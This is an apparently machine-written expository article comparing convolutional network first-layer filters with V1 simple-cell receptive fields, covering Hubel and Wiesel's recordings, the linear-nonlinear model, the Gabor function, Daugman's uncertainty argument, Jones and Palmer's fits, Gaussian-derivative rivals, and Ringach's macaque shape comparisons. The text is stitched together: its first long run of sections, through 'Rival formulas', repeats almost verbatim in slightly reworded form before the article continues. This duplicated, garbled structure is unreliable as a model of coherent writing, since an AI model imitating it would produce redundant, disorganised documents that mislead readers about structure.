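# First-layer filters of convolutional networks compared with V1 simple cells and Gabor models

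## Recordings of simple cells and the Gabor model

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that passes an image through a series of layers, the first of which applies a set of small learned filters to the pixels. After training on photographs, many of these filters look like patches of parallel light and dark stripes, each at its own angle and fading towards its borders. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to similar striped patterns of light. Researchers commonly describe both the filters and the neurons with the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor.

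The first-layer filters of convolutional networks do resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. But two filters can look alike while the systems around them respond differently to the same photograph, and a formula can fit both without explaining why either has its shape. The biological side of the comparison is much older. It rests on recordings that physiologists made in cats from the late 1950s onwards, and on a theory from the 1980s about why a visual system might use such filters.

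### Simple and complex cells

V1 lies in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. In cats it is also called area 17 or striate cortex. It receives signals from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. According to Scientific American, the physiologist David Hubel used to describe V1 as the size of a credit card.

By the 1950s, physiologists knew that the output cells of the retina have round receptive fields, each with a central disc and a surrounding ring that have opposite effects. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light can change the neuron's firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, found a different layout in the cortex. They recorded several hundred cells in 24 anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of the cells closely, for two to nine hours each. They shone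 small spots of light at one place after another and marked where light raised the firing rate (an excitatory region) and where it lowered the rate or produced a burst when the light went off (an inhibitory region).

In one cell the map showed a vertical inhibitory strip, 1° wide and 4° long in visual angle, with an excitatory region on either side. Another cell had the reverse arrangement. A vertical slit of light over its centre excited it strongly, but a horizontal slit there had no effect, because most of the slit fell on the inhibitory flanks. Light covering the whole field also had no effect. The review *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* (Ringach, 2004) reports that the experimenters discovered this orientation tuning by accident, when a cell fired at the moving shadow of a slide's edge as they pushed the slide into their instrument.

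Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) introduced the names in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, classing 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within each region, and the two types of region oppose each other, so a map of the regions predicts, at least qualitatively, how the cell responds to other shapes. For many simple cells, turning the stimulus more than 5° to 10° from the best angle greatly reduced the response. The count of 233 is less certain than it appears, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have shown complex properties on closer study.

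Each complex cell also responded to lines at one angle, but small spots did not produce a usable map of its receptive field. The line's exact position mattered much less than for simple cells, and most of the 70 complex cells responded to a suitably angled slit anywhere in a uniform receptive field. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel described both simple and complex cells in monkeys.

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed wiring schemes for simple and complex cells. In the first, a simple cell is excited by several geniculate cells with round fields, whose excitatory centres lie along a straight line. The centres merge into a long excitatory strip, and the outer parts of the inhibitory rings around them form its flanks. A slit of light along the line activates every input. A complex cell could collect the outputs of simple cells that prefer the same orientation but have staggered fields, so that an edge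 anywhere in the larger field excites some of them. Hubel and Wiesel called both schemes tentative and warned against reading them literally.

### The cell as a linear filter

A simple cell's map amounts to a list of weights, positive where light excites and negative where it inhibits. The linear-nonlinear model makes this exact. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the brightness values of the image points in the receptive field and w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the weights, then

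firing rate = N(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The fixed nonlinear function N converts the sum into a firing rate. It usually returns zero for negative sums, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and rises for positive ones, often as a power of the sum. The neuron then spikes at random around that rate. In the full version Ringach describes, the list x covers the stimulus's spatial layout over roughly the last 300 milliseconds.

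A first-layer filter in a convolutional network does nearly the same arithmetic. It is a small grid of learned weights, for example 11 by 11 pixels with a value for each of three colour channels. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this with the same grid at positions across the image, whereas a V1 neuron covers one place in the visual field and other neurons cover the rest. Anyone can read the network's weights from a file, but physiologists have to estimate a neuron's weights from its spikes.

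The linear-nonlinear model is itself a simplification of the simple cell. Ringach lists several effects that no single filter with a fixed nonlinearity can produce. A pattern at right angles to a cell's preferred orientation can suppress the cell, even though that pattern alone has no effect on it. Responses level off at different heights for different orientations, whereas a fixed ceiling on the firing rate would give the same height for all. Higher contrast makes responses start earlier and shrinks the area over which the cell sums light. Dividing the filter's output by the pooled activity of neighbouring cells, which plain filtering and rectification does not do, would produce many of these effects. The linear model also predicts responses to natural images poorly.

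### The Gabor function

The Gabor function gives the weights of such a filter in a short formula:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

The exponential part is the Gaussian envelope, a smooth hump that confines the filter to one place. The cosine part is the grating that supplies the stripes. Eight numbers fix the result:

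- A sets the overall strength.
- x₀ and y₀ give the centre of the envelope.
- θ is the angle through which the pattern turns. The coordinate x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them.
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes.
- f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel or per degree of visual angle.
- φ is the spatial phase, the position of the stripes relative to the centre of the envelope. At φ = 0 a stripe sits in the middle and the filter is even-symmetric, like a bar. At φ = −90° the centre falls on a boundary between stripes and the filter is odd-symmetric, like an edge.

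A more general version adds a ninth number and lets the envelope tilt relative to the stripes, which staggers the ends of neighbouring stripes.

One row of pixels is enough to show how the filter works. In this example, A = 1, σ₁ = 1.5 pixels, f = 1/6 cycle per pixel and φ = −90°. Dark pixels have the value 0 and bright pixels have the value 1.

| Pixel position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
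| Filter weight | 0 | −0.36 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Edge at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge two pixels to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the edge at the centre, the bright pixels cover all the positive weights and none of the negative ones, so the response is 0.69 + 0.36 = 1.05. Moving the edge two pixels to the right reduces the response to 0.36, about a third of that value. Swapping the bright and dark sides of the centred edge makes the sum −1.05, which rectification sets to zero. This dependence on exact position distinguishes simple cells from complex cells.

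### Daugman's argument for an optimal filter

Marcelja pointed out in 1980 that the measured one-dimensional profiles of simple cells resemble the "elementary signals" that Gabor introduced in 1946 in a theory of communication. John Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions and presented the full argument in 1985.

It begins with a trade-off. A filter can report where something is in the image, and it can report how finely and at what angle the image varies there. To measure spatial frequency precisely, a filter has to span many cycles, and a filter that spans many cycles is vague about position. For one dimension the limit is

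Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π),

where Δx is the spread of the filter's squared weights in space and Δf is the spread of its squared frequency spectrum, both as standard deviations. No filter of any design can do better. In the image plane one such limit holds for each of the two axes.

Gabor had shown that the functions that reach the limit in one dimension are Gaussian envelopes multiplied by a complex wave, which has a cosine as its real part and a sine as its imaginary part. For the envelope in the example above, Δx is 1.06 pixels and Δf is 0.075 cycles per pixel, and their product is exactly 1/(4π). Daugman derived the two-dimensional family that reaches the corresponding limit, with filters of any position, angle, frequency and elongation. A filter that is longer along its stripes has sharper orientation tuning but less precise position in that direction, and the product of the uncertainties stays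 the same. Daugman pictured each filter as filling a cell of the smallest possible size in a four-dimensional space, with two axes for position and two for orientation and spatial frequency, so that a suitable set of filters could cover the space efficiently.

The last step is empirical. Daugman presented evidence that the receptive fields of simple cells look like members of this family, and concluded that such neurons could be said to optimise the joint precision of position and frequency. The mathematics of the limit is secure, so the argument depends on whether the cells have these shapes and whether having them would show that vision is optimal in this sense.

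### The measurements of Jones and Palmer

Jones and Palmer (1987) took up the question of shape with two independent sets of measurements on simple cells in cats.

Jones and Palmer used reverse correlation to make the spatial maps. They flashed small bright and dark spots at random positions and related each spike to the spot that had appeared 50 milliseconds earlier. Positions where bright spots tend to precede spikes get positive weights, and positions where dark spots do get negative weights. If a neuron follows the linear-nonlinear model and the stimulus is sufficiently random, the average stimulus preceding a spike matches the neuron's filter up to a scale factor. According to Ringach, Erich Sutter had mapped a simple cell this way in 1975, using an oscilloscope and two tape recorders whose distance apart set the delay between stimulus and spike. Jones and Palmer were the first to apply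 such measurements to a population of simple cells.

The second set of measurements used drifting gratings instead of spots. In *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) recorded the responses of 36 simple cells to gratings presented in random order from a 16 by 16 array of orientations and spatial frequencies. Every cell responded within one limited region of that array, with a single peak and a smooth decline around it. Cells that responded to both directions of movement also had a second, mirror-image region. Orientation tuning and frequency tuning depended on each other in virtually every cell. In more than half the cells, however, the response separated into one factor for frequency across the stripes and another for frequency along them, as it does for a Gabor function whose envelope lines up with its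 stripes. Most of the others had the slanted response region that a tilted envelope produces.

Jones and Palmer then fitted a Gabor function to each cell by minimizing the squared error. They report a fit for every simple cell and do not separate out a group of failures. The errors left after subtracting the fitted function from the spatial map had no visible structure and did not differ statistically from random error. The fits to the grating data also left small, patternless errors, although those data did not allow a rigorous test. Spatial phases were spread evenly, so bar-like, edge-like and intermediate fields were all common.

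The comparison between the two data sets is the strongest part of the study. If a cell is linear, its spatial map determines its response to every grating, so the two experiments must give the same orientation, frequency and widths. Estimates of most parameters agreed closely. A flexible formula could fit either data set by chance, but it would be unlikely to give matching parameters for both.

Residuals that look like noise are weaker evidence, because more formulas pass that test when the map is noisier. The sample included only simple cells, which physiologists identify by their roughly linear behaviour, so the result does not extend to V1 as a whole. Jones and Palmer call the Gabor function a reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields. In the next sentence they go further and infer that "an optimal strategy has evolved" for sampling images in space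 and frequency together.

### Rival formulas

Other formulas can describe these cells, with varying success. The oldest is the aligned-input scheme. If each geniculate field is a difference of two Gaussians, a narrow one for the centre minus a broad one for the ring, then a row of them gives an elongated field with flanks. Daugman noticed a problem with this scheme. Stretching a centre-surround field produces a filter that looks oriented but has no single best angle, because a grating at any angle can drive it equally well if its frequency is right for that angle.

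Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, tested this in cats by measuring 24 cells, 14 simple and 10 complex, with gratings of many frequencies at many angles. The aligned-input model predicts that a cell's best frequency falls steeply as the grating turns away from the best angle. A Gabor function with a circular envelope predicts a mild fall, to about 87 per cent of the original frequency at 30°. The best frequency did fall in most cells, and in one extreme case it halved within 15°, but in all but a few cells the change was smaller than the aligned-input model required. They concluded that the receptive fields were closer in shape to a Gabor function or a Gaussian derivative, though their data did not distinguish between those two. The result counts against the simplest form of the wiring scheme, but geniculate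 inputs in a less regular arrangement could still build the field.

The Gaussian derivative is the more serious alternative to the Gabor model. The first derivative of a Gaussian across its width is an edge-like filter with one positive and one negative lobe, and the second derivative is a bar with two flanks. The 2025 paper *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* models the simple cell as σᵐ ∂ᵐg, where g is a Gaussian that may be elongated, m is the number of differentiations across the filter's stripes, and σ is a scale factor.

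## Recordings of simple cells and the Gabor model

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that passes an image through a series of layers, the first of which applies small learned filters to the pixels. After training on photographs, many of these filters look like patches of parallel light and dark stripes, each at its own angle and fading towards its edges. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to similar striped patterns of light. Researchers commonly describe both the filters and the neurons' responses with the Gabor function, which multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped curve and is named after the physicist Dennis Gabor.

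First-layer filters do resemble those of simple cells, but two filters can look alike while the systems around them respond differently to the same photograph, and a formula can fit both without explaining why either has its shape. The biological work is much older than the work on networks. It rests on recordings physiologists made in cats from the late 1950s onwards, and on a 1980s theory about why a visual system might use such filters.

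### Simple and complex cells

V1 lies in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. In cats it is also called area 17 or striate cortex. Signals from the retina reach it through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. According to Scientific American, the physiologist David Hubel used to describe V1 as the size of a credit card.

By the 1950s physiologists knew that the output cells of the retina have round receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light can change its firing. In these retinal cells, it consists of a central disc and a surrounding ring with opposite effects. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, found a different layout in the cortex. They recorded several hundred cells in 24 anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of the cells closely, for two to nine hours each.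 They shone small spots of light at one place after another and marked where light raised the firing rate (an excitatory region) and where it lowered the rate or produced a burst when the light went off (an inhibitory region).

In one cell the map showed a vertical inhibitory strip, 1° wide and 4° long in visual angle, with an excitatory region on either side. Another cell had the reverse arrangement. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light over its centre but not to a horizontal slit through the same centre, because most of the horizontal slit fell on the inhibitory flanks. Light that covered the whole field had no effect either. According to Ringach (2004), in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex*, the experimenters discovered this orientation tuning by accident when a cell fired at the moving shadow of a slide's edge as they pushed the slide into their instrument.

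Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) introduced the names "simple" and "complex" in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, classing 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region, and the two types of region oppose each other, so a map of the regions predicts, at least qualitatively, how the cell responds to other shapes. For many simple cells, turning the stimulus more than 5° to 10° from the best angle greatly reduced the response. The count of 233 is uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some might have shown complex properties on closer study.

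Complex cells also responded to lines at one angle, but small spots did not produce a usable map of their receptive fields. The exact position of the line mattered much less than it did for simple cells. More than half of the 70 complex cells had a uniform receptive field and responded to a suitably angled slit anywhere within it. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel described both simple and complex cells in monkeys.

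Hubel and Wiesel also proposed wiring schemes for simple and complex cells. In the first, a simple cell is excited by several geniculate cells whose round fields have excitatory centres lying along a straight line. The centres together form a long excitatory strip, and the outer parts of their inhibitory surrounds form the flanks. A slit of light along the line activates every input at once. A complex cell could receive input from simple cells that prefer the same orientation but have fields at staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the complex cell's larger field excites some of them. Hubel and Wiesel called both schemes tentative and warned against reading them literally.

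### The cell as a linear filter

A simple cell's map amounts to a list of weights, positive where light excites and negative where it inhibits. The linear-nonlinear model makes this exact. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the brightness values of the image points in the receptive field and w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the weights, then

firing rate = N(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The function N is a fixed nonlinearity that usually returns zero for a negative sum, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and rises for positive sums, often as a power of the sum. Spikes then occur at random around that rate. In Ringach's full version, the list x covers roughly the last 300 milliseconds of the stimulus as well as its layout in space.

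A first-layer filter in a convolutional network does nearly the same arithmetic. The filter is a small grid of learned weights, for example 11 by 11 pixels with a weight for each of three colour channels. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this with the same grid at positions across the image, whereas a V1 neuron covers one place in the visual field and other neurons cover the rest. Researchers can read the network's weights from a file, but they have to estimate a neuron's weights from its spikes.

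The linear-nonlinear model simplifies the simple cell. Ringach lists several effects that no single filter with a fixed nonlinearity can produce. A pattern at right angles to a cell's preferred orientation can suppress the cell even though that pattern has no effect when shown alone. Responses level off at different firing rates for different orientations, whereas a fixed ceiling would give the same rate for all. Higher contrast makes responses start earlier and shrinks the area over which the cell adds up light. An extended model that divides the filter's output by the pooled activity of neighbouring cells accounts for several of these effects. The linear model also predicts responses to natural images poorly.

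### The Gabor function

The Gabor function gives the weights of such a filter in a short formula:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

The exponential part is the Gaussian envelope, a smooth hump that confines the filter to one place. The cosine part is the grating that supplies the stripes. Eight numbers fix the result:

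- A sets the overall strength.
- x₀ and y₀ give the centre of the envelope.
- θ is the angle through which the pattern turns. The coordinate x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them.
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes.
- f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel or per degree of visual angle.
- φ is the spatial phase, the position of the stripes relative to the centre of the envelope. At φ = 0 a stripe sits in the middle and the filter is even-symmetric, like a bar. At φ = −90° the centre falls on a boundary between stripes and the filter is odd-symmetric, like an edge.

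A more general version adds a ninth number and lets the envelope tilt relative to the stripes, which staggers the ends of neighbouring stripes.

One row of pixels is enough to show how the filter works. In this example, A = 1, σ₁ = 1.5 pixels, f = 1/6 cycle per pixel and φ = −90°. Dark pixels have the value 0 and bright pixels the value 1.

| Pixel position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
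| Filter weight | 0 | −0.36 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Edge at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge two pixels to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the edge is at the centre, the bright pixels cover all the positive weights and none of the negative ones, so the response is 0.69 + 0.36 = 1.05. Moving the edge two pixels to the right reduces the response to about a third, 0.36. Swapping the bright and dark sides of the centred edge makes the sum −1.05, which rectification sets to zero. A complex cell would respond about equally to all of these edges.

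### Daugman's argument for an optimal filter

Marcelja pointed out in 1980 that the measured one-dimensional profiles of simple cells resemble the "elementary signals" that Gabor introduced in 1946 in a theory of communication. John Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions and published the full argument in 1985.

It begins with a trade-off. A filter can carry information about where something is in the image, and about how finely and at what angle the image varies there. To measure spatial frequency precisely, a filter has to span many cycles, and a filter that spans many cycles is vague about position. For one dimension the limit is

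Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π),

where Δx is the spread of the filter's squared weights in space and Δf is the spread of its squared frequency spectrum, both as standard deviations. No filter of any design can do better. In the image plane one such limit holds for each of the two axes.

Gabor had shown that the functions that reach the limit in one dimension are Gaussian envelopes multiplied by a complex wave, which has a cosine as its real part and a sine as its imaginary part. For the envelope in the example above, Δx is 1.06 pixels and Δf is 0.075 cycles per pixel, and their product is 1/(4π). Daugman derived the two-dimensional family that reaches the corresponding limit, with filters of any position, angle, frequency and elongation. A longer filter is more sharply tuned for orientation but locates features less precisely along its stripes, and the product of the uncertainties stays the same. Daugman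 pictured each filter as filling one cell of the smallest possible size in a four-dimensional space, with two axes for position and two for orientation and spatial frequency. A suitable set of filters could then cover the space efficiently.

The last step of the argument is empirical. Daugman presented evidence that the receptive fields of simple cells resemble members of this family, and concluded that such neurons could be said to optimise the joint precision of position and frequency. The mathematics of the limit is sound, so the argument depends on whether the cells really have these shapes and whether having them would make vision optimal in any useful sense.

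### The measurements of Jones and Palmer

Jones and Palmer (1987) took up the question of shape with two independent sets of measurements on simple cells in cats.

Jones and Palmer used reverse correlation to make the spatial maps. They flashed small bright and dark spots at random positions and related each spike to the spot that had appeared 50 milliseconds earlier. The map has positive weights where bright spots tend to precede spikes and negative weights where dark spots do. When a neuron follows the linear-nonlinear model and the stimulus is sufficiently random, the average of the stimuli preceding spikes recovers the neuron's filter up to a scale factor. Ringach recounts that Erich Sutter had mapped a simple cell this way in 1975, using an oscilloscope and two tape recorders whose distance apart set the delay between stimulus and spike. Jones and Palmer were the first to map a population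 of simple cells.

The second set of measurements used drifting gratings instead of spots. In *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) showed 36 simple cells gratings from a 16 by 16 array of combinations of orientation and spatial frequency, in random order. Every cell responded within a limited region of the array, with a single peak and a smooth decline around it. Cells that responded to both directions of movement had a second, mirror-image region. Orientation tuning and frequency tuning depended on each other in virtually every cell. In more than half the cells, however, the response separated into one factor for frequency across the receptive field's stripes and another for frequency along them, like the response of a Gabor function whose envelope lines up with its stripes. Most of the others had the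 slanted response region that a tilted envelope produces.

Jones and Palmer then searched for the Gabor function that fit each cell with the smallest squared error. They report a fit for every simple cell, with no separate group of failures. When they subtracted the fitted function from the spatial map, the remaining error had no spatial structure and did not differ statistically from random error. The fits to the grating data also left small, patternless errors, although these could not be tested rigorously. Spatial phase varied evenly across its range, so bar-like, edge-like and intermediate receptive fields were all common.

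The agreement between the two data sets is stronger evidence for the Gabor model than either fit alone. If a cell is linear, its spatial map determines its response to every grating, so the two experiments must give the same orientation, frequency and widths. Estimates of most parameters agreed closely. A flexible formula could fit one data set by chance, but the parameters fitted to both would then be unlikely to match.

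Residuals that look like noise are weaker evidence, because more formulas pass this test when the map is noisier. The sample also included only simple cells, which physiologists identify by their roughly linear behaviour, so the result does not extend to V1 as a whole. Jones and Palmer conclude cautiously that the Gabor function is a reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields. In the next sentence they go further and infer that "an optimal strategy has evolved" for sampling images in space and frequency together.

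### Rival formulas

Other formulas also describe these cells, some better than others. The oldest is the aligned-input scheme, which combines a row of geniculate fields. If each field is a difference of two Gaussians, a narrow one for the centre minus a broad one for the surround, the row gives an elongated field with flanks. Daugman noticed a problem with this scheme. Stretching a centre-surround field produces a filter that looks oriented but has no single best angle, because a grating at any angle can drive it equally well if its frequency is adjusted to suit that angle.

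Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, tested this in cats. They measured 24 cells, 14 simple and 10 complex, with gratings of many frequencies at many angles. The aligned-input model predicts that a cell's best frequency falls steeply as the grating turns away from the best angle. A Gabor function with a circular envelope predicts a mild fall, to about 87 per cent of the original frequency at 30°. The best frequency fell in most cells, and in one extreme case it halved within 15°, but in all but a few cells the change was smaller than the aligned-input model required. They concluded that the shapes were closer to a Gabor function or a Gaussian derivative, but their data did not distinguish between those two. This counts against the simplest form of the wiring scheme, though less regularly arranged geniculate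 inputs could still produce the field.

The Gaussian derivative is harder to rule out as a model of simple cells. The first derivative of a Gaussian across its width is an edge-like filter with one positive and one negative lobe, and the second derivative is a bar with two flanks. *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* (2025) models a simple cell as σᵐ ∂ᵐg, where g is a Gaussian that may be elongated, m is the number of differentiations and σ is a scale factor.

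Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, notes that an object's image grows, shrinks and stretches as the viewer moves. The visual system can match responses to the same object across views if it contains correspondingly resized and stretched versions of each filter. Gaussian derivatives meet that condition, and Lindeberg says they model the qualitative shape of simple cells' receptive fields rather well. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* (2023) reports that in both the Gaussian derivative and Gabor models, orientation tuning narrows as the receptive field lengthens along its stripes.

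Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives are nearly interchangeable for receptive fields with few stripes. The seven Gabor weights in the table above have a correlation of 0.99 with a first Gaussian derivative of width 1.1 pixels. No one could tell the two apart using a noisy spot map, and if a Gabor function fits such a cell well, a Gaussian derivative fits it equally well.

Gaussian derivatives and Gabor functions can differ in their response to uniform light. Every Gaussian derivative sums to zero, so it gives no response to an evenly lit field. An odd-symmetric Gabor function also sums to zero, but an even-symmetric one need not. With the envelope and frequency of the worked example and φ = 0, the weights add up to about 1.1, more than the largest single weight, so the filter would respond to uniform light. Hubel and Wiesel found that diffuse light had little or no effect on simple cells.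 The imbalance shrinks quickly as stripes are added. It is 29 per cent of the envelope's total in this example and less than 1 per cent with an envelope twice as wide. For cells with only two or three stripes, the mismatch remains, and a modeller has to subtract a constant or choose another formula.

### Good fit and optimal design

Stork and Wilson (1990), in *Do Gabor functions provide appropriate descriptions of visual cortical receptive fields?*, questioned the Gabor model. One mathematical difficulty is that the functions that reach Daugman's limit are complex-valued, while a neuron's weights are real numbers. A real filter with stripes has two peaks in its frequency spectrum, at f and −f, and the distance between them adds to Δf. For the odd-symmetric filter in the table, the product Δx · Δf is about three times the limit. The only real function that reaches the limit is the plain Gaussian,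 which has no stripes.

The usual reply is to measure the spread around only one peak, or to treat two simple cells with phases 90° apart as the real and imaginary parts of one complex filter. Both methods are reasonable when the filter has many stripes. With few stripes, the two peaks overlap, so the first method is only approximate, while the second makes the optimum a property of a pair of cells, which fits to single cells cannot establish.

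Field (1987) raised the deeper objection that a code's efficiency depends on the statistics of the images it represents, while Daugman's result concerns how well filters fill the space of positions and frequencies, whatever the images. A Gabor code would be quite inefficient for a wide variety of images. An argument for optimality therefore has to specify what the code is for and what it will encode. It also depends on which quantities the uncertainty principle relates. *How Uncertainty bounds the shape index of simple cells* (Barbieri, Citti and Sarti, 2013) uses an uncertainty principle for position and orientation to derive bounds on the shapes of cat and macaque cells.

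Daugman's limit also cannot explain why some Gabor shapes are missing among simple cells. Every member of the complex Gabor family reaches the limit equally well, from a round blob to a long field with a dozen stripes, but Ringach found that simple cells in cats and macaques cover only a narrow range of these shapes. The values of the fitted parameters are therefore a stricter test than the quality of the fit when comparing simple cells with trained networks.

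## Direct comparisons of filter shape

Filters that all fit the Gabor function can still differ in how many stripes they have and how long the stripes are. Comparing those features takes some care, because a network's filters come in pixels and a neuron's receptive field comes in degrees of visual angle. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, removed the units by measuring the envelope in periods of its own grating:

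nx = σx · f and ny = σy · f

Here σx and σy are the envelope widths across and along the stripes (σ₁ and σ₂ in the Gabor formula), and f is the spatial frequency. Most of the visible pattern lies within two widths of the centre, so a filter shows about 4nx light-dark cycles. The table gives the two numbers for a made-up network filter and three variations on it. The made-up filter extends the one-row example above into two dimensions.

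| Filter | σx (pixels) | σy (pixels) | f (cycles per pixel) | nx | ny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Example at twice the size | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1/12 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Example with finer stripes | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Blob | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The example filter has one dark and one light stripe. Enlarging it doesn't change nx or ny, and neither would moving it, rotating it or shifting its phase. Doubling its frequency under the same envelope gives it about two full cycles and moves it away from the origin on a plot of ny against nx. The blob is a single light patch with no visible stripes, and it is close to the origin.

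The number nx determines both how many stripes a filter has and how selective it is for spatial frequency, so "many stripes" and "narrow bandwidth" describe the same property. At nx = 0.5, the response stays above half its peak over a range of about 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency). At nx = 1, the range is about half an octave.

### Simple cells in the macaque

Ringach recorded from anaesthetised macaques and mapped each simple cell's receptive field by reverse correlation. The stimuli were gratings rather than spots, shown in rapid sequence with varying orientation, frequency and phase. The map is a weighted sum of these gratings. The eye must stay very still, because for a cell tuned to four cycles per degree, a movement of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the measured phase by 48°. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eye might have moved, leaving 70 cells.

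Gabor functions fitted these cells reasonably well, as they had in cats. In the plot of nx and ny, the cells lay close to a single curve that starts near the origin, so fields with more stripes tended to have longer stripes. Many cells were blob-like and responded to a broad range of orientations. Half of the cells lay within 0.43 of the origin. The example filter in the table, at a distance of 0.47, would be typical of macaque cells, while the version with finer stripes, at 0.94, would lie much farther out than most.

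Jones and Palmer's cat cells fell in a similar region, shifted slightly towards fewer stripes. Ringach suggested that the small spots used in the cat study might explain the shift, because a spot at the faint edge of a receptive field may not push the neuron past its firing threshold, which would make the envelope look too small.

The phases differed more. Reversing light and dark, or taking the mirror image, leaves a filter's basic shape unchanged, so Ringach folded all phases into the range from 0° (even-symmetric) to 90° (odd-symmetric). The macaque cells clustered at the two ends of this range, whereas all the earlier studies in cats had found a uniform spread. Blob-like cells tended to be even-symmetric because they have no stripes to shift, and sharply tuned cells tended to be odd-symmetric.

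Ringach ran simulated cells with random phases through the same procedure and found no bias towards either end. Earlier studies may have obscured the clusters by including cells whose phase drifts during the response, or by measuring only a one-dimensional profile, although Jones and Palmer used two-dimensional maps. Cats and monkeys may also differ.

### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

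Ringach then put two theories of V1 to the same test. Both start from the idea that simple cells represent natural images efficiently, and both learn from photographs without labels. They describe an image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns:

image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + error

Independent component analysis (ICA) adjusts the patterns φ until the coefficients a are as statistically independent as possible. Sparse coding also pushes most coefficients toward zero for any one image, and it usually has more patterns than the image has pixels. In both theories a neuron's response represents a coefficient, so its receptive field is the filter that computes the coefficient, not the pattern itself. For ICA, inverting the matrix of patterns gives the filters. For sparse coding, Ringach used maps that Bruno Olshausen had made by simulating a reverse-correlation experiment on the model.

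Gabor functions approximately described the filters from both ICA and sparse coding, but the distributions of filter shapes did not match those of real cells. The ICA filters had nearly the same shape, apart from position, angle and size, and had more stripes than the real cells. The sparse-coding filters were more varied, but the vast majority also had too many stripes. Neither theory produced a significant number of blob-like filters. Sparse coding did reproduce the preference for odd symmetry among sharply tuned cells.

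Ringach did not take this as a refutation, because the shapes depend on the choice of images, how they are prepared and the fitting algorithm, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly. Later results are mixed. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) fitted Gabor functions to another kind of learned filter and found errors barely distinguishable from zero. Adding more filters covered positions, frequencies and angles more densely but left the distribution of shapes unchanged. By contrast, *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) describes the patterns in sparse codes as mostly Gabor-like when there are few of them and more varied when they outnumber the pixels. Rehn and Sommer reported that their 2007 model, which lets only a few units be active at once, predicts the diverse shapes of cortical receptive fields. *Role of homeostasis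 in learning sparse representations* (2007) cites their work as one of the comparisons with macaque data.

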